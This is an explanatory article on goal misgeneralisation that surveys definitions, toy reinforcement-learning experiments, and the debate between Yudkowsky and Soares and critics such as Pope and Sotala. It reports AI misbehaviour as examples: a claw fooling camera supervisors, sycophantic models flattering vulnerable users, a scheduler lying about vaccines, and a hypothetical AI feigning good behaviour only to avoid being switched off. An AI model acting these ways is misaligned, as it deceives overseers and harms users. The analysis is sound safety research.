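# Goal misgeneralisation when the world changes faster than a learned policy can be updated

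## Learned policies, proxies and the speed of updating

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a machine-learning system stays competent after its surroundings change but pursues a goal its designers never intended, even though its training feedback was correct. The name dates from 2022. Much of the evidence comes from small video-game worlds, where an experimenter can change one feature and watch how the trained system responds.

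The speed of the change matters because the usual fix is retraining, which takes time. Until retraining finishes, the policy continues its old behaviour as skilfully as before. Researchers disagree about how much damage this can do, and about whether anyone could predict the unintended goal from the training.

### How reward selects a policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the system observes its environment and acts, and a reward function supplied by the designers scores the result with a number. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In current systems a neural network computes the policy, so the policy changes when the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, often billions of them) change. Early in training the actions are close to random. The training algorithm repeatedly gathers a batch of experience,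 estimates which actions led to more reward than usual, and adjusts the weights to make those actions more likely in similar situations. An *update* is a lasting change to the policy.

The algorithm strengthens whatever in the network produced a high-scoring action, regardless of why the action scored well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, treats this as a form of selection. Suppose a circuit makes grabbing more likely whenever rubbish is near. If grabbing near rubbish earns reward, training gives that circuit more influence over behaviour, along with any other circuit whose output coincides with rewarded actions. In the essay's words, "seeking correlates of being selected is selected for". Arguments of this kind have been mostly qualitative, but Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework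 for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common.

A policy can get a perfect score in training without tracking the *intended goal*, what the designers wanted the system to achieve. It may consist of *heuristics*, rules of thumb that usually work in familiar conditions but don't include an explanation of why they work. Those heuristics may follow a *proxy*, a feature that correlated with the intended goal during training.

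*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that involves no neural network and can be checked by hand. An assistant learns a customer's taste in flights from her past bookings. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and a night-flight marker (1 or 0), and books the flight with the highest score. The customer's real weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. On one occasion she chose the non-stop flight out of three.

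| Flight | Score with her real weights (−1, −5, −3) | Score with other weights (1, −5, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights pick the flight she picked and reproduce her other recorded booking. But the second set describes someone who enjoys paying more and flying at night. An assistant that has learned it will book her the worst flight available as soon as the number of stops no longer decides the choice. The data contained no mistakes, but they fit both sets of weights. Which set the assistant learns depends on the learning system's *inductive bias*, its tendency to learn some of the rules that fit its data rather than others, and on accidents such as the random values the weights start from.

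### The red-seeking lander

Matthew Barnett's 2020 thought experiment applies the same mechanism to a policy that acts in the world. A network learns to fly a simulated lunar lander, using its thrusters to come down on a landing pad. A pad is defined by the two flags that enclose it, but during training every pad is also red, and the lander's observations include the colour. The network gets the usual reward for landing on the pad.

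Steering for the ground between the flags and steering for red ground earn the same reward in every training episode. Suppose the network settles on red. The learned policy then amounts to a short list of cases:

- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right thruster at 50%.
- If the red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right thruster at 45%.
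- If the red ground is directly below, run both thrusters at 35%.

Then the lander goes into service at a new site, where a crater is red and the pad is blue. This is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system trained on and those it now encounters. The three cases still apply, so the lander locates the red ground, corrects its drift, throttles back and lands in the crater.

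No part of the lander has malfunctioned. It locates the red ground correctly, so better sensors would only make it land in the crater more precisely. A designer who replayed every training episode would find good landings, correctly scored. The policy's *acquired goal*, the outcome it reliably brings about in both old and new conditions, is landing on red ground. But the list contains no goal and no search for ways to reach one, so Barnett used it to argue that a system can fail in this way without any inner objective.

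### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation for reinforcement learning. It occurs when an agent trained on a reward function *R* achieves low reward in a changed environment because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimise a different reward, *R′*. The paper calls *R* the intended objective and *R′* the behavioural objective.

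"Appears to optimise" needs a test, and theirs compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. On one explanation an agent pursuing some reward function produced it. On the other a "device" did, a fixed policy that optimises nothing. Averaging over many candidate rewards and many candidate devices *d* gives each explanation a probability:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

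The η terms are prior weights, set before anyone observes the behaviour. The first likelihood is often taken to be proportional to exp(*R*(τ)), so a trajectory becomes exponentially more probable as its reward under *R* increases. A policy misgeneralises its goal if test reward is low and, on average over its trajectories in the new environment, the agent explanation accounts for the behaviour better than the device explanation. Bayes' rule then ranks the candidate rewards, and the most probable one is the best guess at the behavioural objective.

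The lander would probably count as goal-directed, since an agent seeking red ground would descend smoothly into a red crater and very few arbitrary fixed policies would do the same. But this depends on the priors, and anyone who gave short if-then lists a high prior weight could conclude that the lander is a device. The other half of the definition is even less precise. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formalise goal-directedness but never specify what counts as low reward.

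Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would get it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it already does well at that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. They add that the definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to desire to pursue it.

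Shah and colleagues require that the system could have achieved the intended goal. The definition by Langosco and colleagues has no such requirement, so the two definitions can classify the same failure differently. A lander that can hold a steady descent should need only brief retraining to head for blue pads, so its flight into the crater counts as goal misgeneralisation under the stricter definition. If the same lander had a camera that registered only red, it would fly the same path into the same crater, but no small adjustment could take it to a blue pad, and the stricter definition would treat the failure as one of capability. This definition is more precise, but it depends on what "a little tuning" means, and Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

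Current usage is simpler than either definition. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science written for governments, described a system that follows an objective correctly in training but applies it in unintended ways elsewhere. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) instead attributed the failure to learning a goal that fits the training data but generalises wrongly to new data. Neither description depends on whether the system could have done what its designers wanted. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the failure as one case of a broader problem, *goal generalisation*, which is predicting from an agent's training how it will behave in unfamiliar environments.

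### Incompetence and bad rewards

*Capability misgeneralisation*, in which a system becomes incompetent after a distribution shift, is the more familiar failure. Shah and colleagues show both failures in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, usually by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and was penalised repeatedly. Standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1. The agent did much worse when it failed competently than when it failed incompetently, because its skill led it to penalties it would otherwise have missed.

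The two failures also respond differently to better prediction. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those predicted results. Better prediction makes the system more competent in new surroundings, but if the scoring part is biased, it also makes the system more effective at reaching the wrong result.

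A badly specified reward is a separate problem that can look similar. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that was supposed to grasp a ball. Human supervisors judged it through a camera, and it learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to be grasping it. Those supervisors rewarded the wrong behaviour, whereas the lander was rewarded in training only for landings its designers wanted, so checking the reward function would not have exposed the problem.

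In practice, it can be hard to tell goal misgeneralisation from a faulty reward. Shah and colleagues offer InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, as a possible case of goal misgeneralisation, because it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Perhaps it had learned to be informative from harmless questions, where being informative was always right. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness above harmlessness, and they may have preferred answers like that one. If they did, the reward was at fault. Outsiders seldom know enough about the training feedback to decide between the two explanations.

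### When the failure happens, and how fast

Goal misgeneralisation in a fast-changing world requires four conditions. A proxy must have closely matched the intended goal in training, and a later change must separate the two. The system must remain competent after that change, and any update must come too late to correct the policy.

Langosco and colleagues regard the first three conditions as easy to meet, because almost any realistic task needs training varied enough to produce robust skills, and complex environments contain many proxies. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee the failure, since the system might still learn the intended goal. Proxies have an advantage because they are often simpler than the goal, or denser, which means they give the learner a signal more often. For example, redness is a single property of a patch of ground, whereas recognising a pad by its flags involves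 two objects and the relation between them.

The fourth condition concerns time. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI scheduler that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She liked meeting friends in restaurants, so "book what she prefers" and "book a restaurant" gave the same result in every training example. When the pandemic arrives, the scheduler keeps pushing restaurants and tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease. The absence of a pandemic was one of many features that stayed fixed throughout training. Others they list are the absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries. A proxy can depend on any of these features without anyone noticing until the feature changes.

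The amount of harm depends on how fast the world moves away from the conditions of training and how fast updates bring the policy back into line. Suppose that landing pads change from red to blue over ten years and the operators retrain the lander every month on recent landings. Each month's data include a few more blue pads, and steering for red gradually stops working. If someone instead repaints all the pads overnight, every landing until the next retraining is at risk. A policy's *update lag* is the distance between what it is fitted to and what the present environment requires.

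A system may also adjust its behaviour in response to recent observations while its weights stay fixed. This *in-context adaptation* can be much faster than retraining, but a system may fail to adapt even when it has the necessary information. For example, the agent that followed the anti-expert kept doing so even though it could observe its own penalties throughout.

Constant retraining does not solve the problem either. Ngo and colleagues note that the world keeps changing and that a policy under continued training changes too, which alters the situations it encounters. For them, a key question is whether misgeneralised behaviour is corrected before it does unacceptable harm or becomes hard to correct.

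Shah and colleagues studied late correction in Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns a point for each tree it chops on a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees. New trees appear more readily when more are standing. The chance is about 0.29 with nine trees left, about 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. The agent learns continuously, and each running copy loads the newest weights every 128 steps. At first it chopped so clumsily that trees stayed plentiful and every gain in skill raised its reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" as well as "chop sustainably". Once it became good at chopping, it cut down all the trees in most of its 256 parallel environments. Reward stayed near zero for a long stretch before the agent learned to leave scarce trees alone and the trees recovered. In other runs, where the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the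 agent cut down the last trees before it had learned to spare any, and they never grew back.

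## The view that the new goal cannot be foreseen

In each example so far, someone could name the proxy (red ground, restaurants, fast chopping). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody will be able to do this for a very capable system until the proxy and the intended goal have already diverged. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president. They make this argument in chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), "You Don't Get What You Train For", and extend it in the online *Resources for Chapter 4*.

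The argument has four steps:

1. Training keeps the mechanism that is easiest to find, provided it improves behaviour straight away.
2. Many different drives would have produced the same good record in training, so the record doesn't show which of them the system acquired.
3. As the system becomes more competent, it gains options that training never contained.
4. The option that best satisfies the drive need not serve the purpose that the drive served in training.

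In this argument, a drive is an urge that a system acts on for its own sake, whatever the urge originally helped to achieve. Most of the evidence comes from biology, where natural selection stands in for the training algorithm and success at passing on genes stands in for reward. Critics dispute this comparison. For example, *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* likens training to animal breeding instead.

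### Squirrels and sugar

Many ancestral squirrels starved in winter before they could mate in spring. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an essay in the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts survived a little more often, until squirrels had an inborn compulsion to hoard. A squirrel doesn't need to know that hoarding helps pass on its genes, and it may not even know that hoarding leads to food later.

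Yudkowsky and Soares compare this animal with an imaginary squirrel that wants only to pass on its genes and stores nuts as part of a plan. The planner would probably do better. A few studies suggest that real squirrels fail to recover 70% or more of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they are, and a planner could pick places that were easier to remember and safer from thieves. But a planner needs concepts of winter, eating and mating, and an understanding of how they connect. Squirrels had to survive winters before any of them could have had such a brain, and a simple urge to hide nuts was much easier for selection to produce.

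Beavers show that an urge of this kind requires little understanding. They plug holes when they hear running water, but in experiments they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced.

The human taste for sugar has a similar history. To make people want food because it was nutritious, selection would have needed genes for a concept of health, for knowledge of how a food's healthiness relates to its taste and smell, and for connecting all this to appetite. It was much simpler to connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system, and this worked because sweetness correlated with nutrition, and nutrition with reproduction.

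These examples add to the idea of training as selection by showing that order matters. Simple urges come first because they help the organism before it understands anything. Yudkowsky and Soares think it "fairly likely" that a superintelligence trained by gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, would likewise pass through a stage with many shallow drives and keep some of them. Yudkowsky had made the point more abstractly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he published in June 2022. He sees no reason to expect that the first high-scoring solutions a limited search finds will also contain the scoring rule as a goal.

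### Organisms as executors of adaptations

The idea is older than the debate about AI. In a 1992 chapter on the psychological foundations of culture, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that individual organisms are best understood as executing adaptations rather than maximising fitness. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce, and fitness is success at passing on genes. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they explain that natural selection cannot "see" an individual in a particular situation and fit its behaviour to that situation. It can act only through which ancestors had offspring.

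Yudkowsky took the title of his 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, from a phrase by Tooby and Cosmides. He compares an adaptation to a Phillips screwdriver. Its designer meant it to turn screws, but it will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, because that purpose existed only in the designer's mind. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that makes its owner want more of what it just ate. Fifty thousand years ago that circuitry led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce and vital. Today it leads many people to overeat, which harms their health and, Yudkowsky argues, their chances of having children. Overeating is too recent a problem for selection to have updated the taste bud much in response.

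According to the LessWrong wiki, if taste buds maximised fitness, people whose diets had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Taste buds don't adapt to present conditions in this way, though Yudkowsky and Soares concede that knowledge of nutrition sometimes changes what people eat, even against their cravings. So a drive can persist after it stops being useful, even in an organism that knows what has gone wrong, and the drive and that knowledge then push behaviour in opposite directions.

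In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky argues that selection never gave humans the single goal of spreading their genes partly because brains became able to understand that goal too late. The first brain to represent the concept of natural selection did so less than two centuries ago, long after human appetites were established. The modern notion of inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the reproduction of relatives, is even more abstract.

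### Two theories of human motives

A system's good record in training tells us little about its goals. Soares explained why in an interview for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), using two theories about ancestral humans. One is that they care about reproduction itself and pursue everything else as a means to it. The other is that they care about different things that happen to lead to children, and will invent birth control once they have the technology. Both theories predict equally well that cleverer humans will leave more descendants in the ancestral environment, so by Bayes' rule, seeing this happen leaves the odds between the theories unchanged, however much such evidence accumulates.

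The theories make different predictions only later. Soares says that if people cared about reproduction above all, they would compete for places in sperm banks and egg banks as hard as they compete for higher education. An early observer might have found a hint by watching humans gorge on honeycomb, but only if they knew to look for it.

Soares concludes that an AI's ordinary good behaviour is weak evidence about its motives and that odd failures are better evidence. This concession limits the argument, because if unusual cases carry information about the acquired goal, a researcher who constructs enough of them in advance should be able to learn something about it. How much they can learn is a question for experiment.

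In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the system should stay competent after the shift even though its new goal cannot be foreseen. He reasons that a false belief eventually produces a false prediction, and training then corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that agrees with the intended one in every training case but departs from it elsewhere. Systems trained in different ways should therefore reach roughly the same understanding of the world, while their goals can vary. He summarises this as "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where alignment means the match between what a system pursues and what its designers wanted.

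### Why energy does not predict sucralose

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains why Yudkowsky and Soares find sucralose, an artificial sweetener with no energy or nutritional value, significant. Prehistoric people who sought energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar instead of giving them a desire for energy.

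An observer of those people who knew only that selection had rewarded them for obtaining enough energy would reasonably guess that their descendants, once they had chemistry and factories, would eat foods that supply more energy for less effort. The observer would not expect them to manufacture a powder that supplies none. "Obtain enough energy" accurately describes what the behaviour achieved in the old environment, but the drive responds to a signal from the tongue. To foresee sucralose, the observer would have to know that the drive was attached to sweetness and that some molecule could trigger the sweetness sensors without providing energy. Nothing in the ancestral diet would have suggested the second fact. Modern consumers even choose sucralose because it lacks calories, which is the opposite of the preference the observer would have predicted.

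Another example from the book is less decisive. As *And it was surprisingly good* retells it, aliens who had studied human evolution closely could work out that humans would crave fat, sugar and salt. They might then predict that humans would like bear fat covered with honey and salt flakes, rather than ice cream. But "something fatty, sweet and salty" describes ice cream fairly well. The aliens would still have predicted the general character of the preference, which is what a forecaster needs for many practical purposes. Sucralose is a stronger example because even the general description, food that supplies energy, does not fit it.

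The peacock's tail, which also appears in the book, suggests however that selection can produce results nobody would have guessed even while the environment stays much the same. The tail makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch, yet no new technology separated a drive from its old purpose. AI Frontiers attributes such traits partly to chance.

### Contraception and the speed of change

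*AGI Ruin* uses contraception, which separates sex from reproduction as sucralose separates sweetness from energy, to make an argument about timing. Yudkowsky describes modern humans as emerging over 50,000 years, with farming appearing after about 40,000. Farming changed how people lived, but it did not immediately break the link between what they wanted and what spread their genes. Much later, many technologies, including contraception, arrived in what he calls "one very fast burst" relative to the speed of natural selection. People also began to reflect on themselves more, and culture shaped more of their behaviour. Many of the conditions that had kept human drives in line with reproduction failed at about the same time.

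Natural selection updates a population only over many generations, as some people leave more descendants than others. The 10,000 years since farming began amount to about 400 generations of 25 years each. Modern contraceptives have been widespread for only a few generations, so any selection in response to them has barely started.

Unlike the lunar lander, whose landing pads were painted blue by somebody else, humans invented contraception themselves, using abilities that selection had favoured because they helped people reproduce. When a system changes its own environment, the changes can come faster as the system becomes more competent, so a fixed schedule of updates that was adequate at first may become too slow. Yudkowsky expects something like this in AI. He thinks a sharp gain in capability would break many of the conditions for good behaviour at roughly the same time, before the operators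 had noticed that they were relying on those conditions.

Yudkowsky has little historical evidence for this, as he half acknowledges when he calls humanity "our one data point" for an optimisation process that produced general intelligence. His conclusion also requires an AI's abilities to grow, and to change its situation, faster than people can notice the problem and retrain it. Developers can retrain a model in far less time than natural selection takes to change a species, so a burst of change that was too fast for selection need not be too fast for them.

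### Flattery in language models

Yudkowsky and Soares think that language models already have drives like the squirrel's. Their main example is flattery. Developers wanted models to help people, but in training they often reinforced answers that users liked. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that the models acquired something like a basic impulse to flatter, which is mostly harmless but dangerous when a user is close to psychosis.

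Soares gives a version that closely fits the definition of goal misgeneralisation. Suppose nobody who gave a thumbs-up during training was prone to psychosis. Helping those people and flattering them would have earned nearly the same approval, so the data could not determine which of the two the model should learn. After release, the model also talks with vulnerable people, and helping them requires different behaviour from flattering them. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that models such as Claude and ChatGPT readily agree that they should not drive people towards psychosis and can describe how to avoid it. If so, the failure is not due to ignorance, and it probably meets even the stricter definition by Shah and colleagues.

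As with InstructGPT, a faulty reward could explain much of this behaviour if raters preferred flattery to honest help even in ordinary cases. *AGI Ruin* treats this as a separate difficulty, in which human raters make regular, predictable errors and a system that accurately learns their judgements also learns their errors. Soares himself says the line between the two explanations is blurry here.

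He also says that when ChatGPT flattered users too much, OpenAI could only instruct it to stop, and that this largely failed. He leaves out that OpenAI withdrew the update to its GPT-4o model after users complained, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports. Before then, one user who pretended to have an eating disorder had asked for affirmations and received aphorisms praising hunger. The developer could still correct the problem, though some harm was possible before it did.

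It is uncertain how far the likeness to squirrels extends. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (August 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares consider Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. It has 126 layers, each with about four successive operations, so it can perform only about 500 operations in a row before it must produce the next piece of text. Their "wild guess" is that such a model is an enormous collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns, with some deeper structure, and they compare its planning to that of a beaver building a dam. They grant that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow.

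Flattery is also a problem for the claim that acquired goals can't be foreseen. Yudkowsky and Soares write that theorists had predicted for decades that systems would learn to win approval instead of doing good, so people did foresee the proxy, at least in outline. Their best reply is that flattery is more like the honeycomb than the sucralose, because it is what the drive produces while the system's options are still limited. AI Frontiers describes a system with more power over its surroundings that finds drugging people is the best way to get expressions of happiness. Someone could identify the drive correctly and still fail to foresee that outcome.

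### From mismatch to disaster

The argument contains claims of very different strength. The most modest is that *some* mismatch will appear between what designers want and what a capable system pursues. This follows if proxies are easier to find than the intended goal and the training data fit both. The biological examples and the small reinforcement learning experiments support this claim well, although neither shows how often a mismatch will occur.

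A much stronger claim is that nobody can work out beforehand what the mismatch will be. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares's book as saying that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want outside that context. Yudkowsky and Soares defend the claim by arguing that much depends on accidents, and that if evolution ran again from around the level of the jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce the same values.

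They also argue that gradient descent leaves even more possibilities open. The human genome has only about three billion DNA bases, or some 750 megabytes, so natural selection strongly favours compact solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a compact way to achieve this. A network with billions of separately adjustable weights has room for many patterns of conversation, so it can learn to sound friendly in each situation without becoming a friend. This is a stronger reason to doubt that AI training will reproduce human kindness than to think that researchers who can inspect the data, rerun the training and test the result will be unable to predict what it will produce.

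Yudkowsky and Soares need further premises to conclude that the outcome would be disastrous, because a goal can be unknown without being harmful. They believe that only a vanishingly small share of the drives that training might produce would remain compatible with human flourishing in all circumstances. They add that the system will be powerful enough to get its way and will want resources that people need, so it could do harm without being hostile. AI Frontiers reports their comparison with orangutans, whose forests people destroy because they want the land, not because they dislike the animals.

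On this view the outcome is easier to predict than the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to playing against Stockfish, a chess program that will beat any human although nobody can say which moves it will make. The comparison depends on Stockfish's aim being known and opposed to its opponent's. If nobody can foresee an AI's goal, they have to show that it would conflict with people's goals, and for this they rely entirely on the argument from proportions. That argument assumes that training selects from the possible drives more or less without regard to whether people could live with them, so it depends on how training selects drives as well as on how many there are.

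## The view that the comparison with evolution misleads

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares would remove evolution from the debate altogether. Others keep the comparison and draw the opposite lesson.

### Learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison most strongly. The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment in AI development when a system's abilities suddenly broaden and the methods that had kept it well behaved stop working. People who expect it often cite human history, in which technology advanced enormously while the human brain barely changed. Pope thinks this rapid advance had a cause specific to evolution.

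He describes two processes, one inside the other. Natural selection changes a species' genes slightly in each generation. The genes build a brain, which then learns throughout life from reward signals and errors in its own predictions. A person's values form during this learning, which natural selection never supervises.

Learning is also far faster than selection. Pope assumes that a brain makes only two updates a second (small changes from learning, not genetic changes) and that a generation lasts 20 years:

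$$2 \times (60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365) \times 20 \approx 1.26 \times 10^{9}$$

Pope estimates that the brain updates about 1.2 billion times for each step of natural selection. In other animals, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, but human culture preserves some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. Pope thinks the burst came when humans stopped losing nearly everything they learned.

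AI training does not waste a comparable amount of learning. To reproduce evolution's arrangement, a developer would have to let a network learn for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. Developers instead put most of their computing power into a single large run, because that produces more capable systems than millions of tiny ones. Each new model does start from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last, so recovering all the earlier computation would not multiply progress by anything like a billion. Pope adds that experiments with one learning process inside another have given little reason to make the inner one dominant. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner process, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of it.

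In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks why the gap has to be so large, since an inner process that was better at the relevant task might already escape control. Pope himself says AI progress could suddenly accelerate if AI systems did AI research or sought out new training data for themselves. Mowshowitz thinks both routes closely resemble humans teaching other humans. He expects that an AI with a human researcher's skills, running faster and in many copies, would speed up development by orders of magnitude. Pope accepts that progress could be fast, but he denies that either route would by itself break the methods that keep AI systems well behaved.

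They also disagree about what counts as evidence. Let *G* be the claim that optimisation processes in general tend to produce such bursts. The human burst supports *G* only as far as this ratio exceeds 1:

$$\frac{P(\text{human burst} \mid G)}{P(\text{human burst} \mid \text{not } G)}$$

Pope reads Soares as putting the top number near 1 and the bottom number near 0. Pope puts both near 1, because a billion-fold gap followed by the invention of culture would produce a burst whether or not *G* was true. Mowshowitz asks him to imagine that civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and that people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argues that this history would surely have been reassuring, so the actual history should be somewhat worrying. Pope answers that such a world would break almost all his models of how optimisation works. Mowshowitz then grants that if evolution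 was bound to produce the burst, people should stop citing it and discuss the mechanisms that made the burst inevitable. That seems right, and the burst is then weak evidence about systems that lack those mechanisms.

### Separate training runs

Pope's other argument bears more directly on goal misgeneralisation. Everyone learns from birth in the environment of their own time, so Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs of the same system on different data. The comparison with evolution instead treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Separate runs on different data can be expected to produce different behaviour, so the difference between ancestral and modern humans does not show what a policy does when it meets new conditions after training.

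This does not reassure Mowshowitz. He argues that if the result depends on the data and conditions of each run, AI training results will too, and developers keep changing both. Pope replies by asking where else a system's goals could come from. His reply is more reassuring for AI than it would be for evolution, because developers choose an AI's training data, whereas natural selection did not determine what modern children grow up with.

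The objection works better against some biological examples than others. People learn to like a particular dish within their lifetime, whereas the inherited response to sweetness stayed fixed while the world changed. But that response is part of the brain's reward signal, and someone who comes to like sucralose has learned what the signal rewarded. If lifetime learning is the right counterpart of AI training, the sugar case looks more like a faulty reward than like goal misgeneralisation. The reward signal is also slower to adapt than the learned behaviour, since a person can change what they eat within days while the signal changes only over many generations.

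Yudkowsky and Soares agree that AI training differs greatly from natural selection, but they think the difference makes matters worse, because a network has room for imitations of friendship that would not have fit in the compact human genome. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they extend this argument to honesty. They suggest that some humans value honesty for its own sake partly because our ancestors had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. They conclude that even an exact copy of the ancestral environment would not give AI systems human values.

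But a learner that absorbs more detail may also fit its designers' intentions more closely. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* points out that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time, which contradicts the idea that training for something never produces it. Soares would answer, as he does about ancestral humans, that good performance in familiar conditions fits several goals equally well. The successes therefore show that training can produce the intended behaviour, but most of them do not test what happens when a proxy and the intended goal diverge.

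### What selection favoured

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that the usual argument from evolution misdescribes what selection does when it assumes that natural selection optimised humans for genetic fitness. He keeps the comparison with evolution but thinks it gives some grounds for hope.

He imagines breeding 100 moths to be lighter. One gene controls their colour, and each moth has two copies of it, each either light or dark. The breeder lets all the moths with two light copies breed, along with three-quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. Each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

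| Moths | Number | Number that breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light copies | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The population started with 120 light copies and 80 dark ones. Dividing the totals by these numbers gives the light version a fitness of 45 and the dark version a fitness of 32.5, and the light version's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The breeder was aiming for light moths, but the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured them. The equations would be the same if the selection had come from birds eating the moths.

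In nature, the favoured trait also changes. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became harder for birds to see and grew more common. When the pollution cleared, the light ones recovered. A developer training a system to classify pictures does not keep reversing the criterion for success. Sotala therefore expects an AI to acquire what it was trained for more reliably than humans acquired any single goal.

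A commenter on the essay objected that the moths' colours did not change at random. Selection favoured whichever colour helped them survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction describe its target better than a list of colours does. The commenter added that reinforcement learning can also have targets that change. For example, AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, might earn reward for a tactic early in training and stop earning it once its opponents had learned to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo's training always rewarded winning, even if the tactics changed. The commenter's argument about the moths is stronger, but Sotala's point holds for what brains learn from, since no human brain ever received a reward signal that measured fitness itself.

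Sotala also claims that people mostly still want what their ancestors were selected to want. Sexual desire alone was never enough to produce descendants, because an infant dies without years of care. Selection also favoured wanting to have and protect children, and both desires remain common. He cites a 2022 study in which only 22% of respondents neither had nor wanted children.

Sotala also denies that modern contraception suddenly let people put other things before having children. Parents in some foraging societies have long limited their families by infanticide. Anthropologists recorded it after 54 of 141 births among the Ayoreo of Bolivia. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala infers that humans inherited a way of weighing children against their other desires. On this account, modern families are smaller because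 the same weighing still works as it did but under new conditions.

### Weak and strong versions

Sotala's exchange with the commenter led him to separate two arguments that he thought people often confused.

- **Weak version:** once a drive exists, it goes on operating even if its effects no longer match its original purpose. So training an AI to pursue a goal in one context gives no particular reason to expect that it will pursue the same goal when the context has changed enough.
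- **Strong version:** humans now do things completely divorced from what selection favoured. So there is strong reason to expect that an AI's behaviour will depart from its intended goal until the goal is practically unrecognisable.

Sotala accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one. The commenter replied that the strong version is unnecessary because the weak one is "the only and sufficient argument". Suppose an AI has always wanted to make tiny metal squiggles, and keeps people happy only because unhappy people would switch it off. If people lose the power to switch it off, its behaviour could change completely without any new drive appearing.

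The commenter also argued that some drives leave behaviour much more open than others. The drive to blink is hardly more than the act of blinking, whereas altruism and the fear of death specify almost nothing about how to act on them. For most of history those motives could not lead anyone to eradicate a disease, but once people understood how diseases worked, they led to laboratories, international organisations and the end of smallpox. Sotala replied that ancient people would still have understood why anyone would want to destroy a disease, and that if an AI's drives carried over to new situations in such a recognisable way, people would generally be happy with the result.

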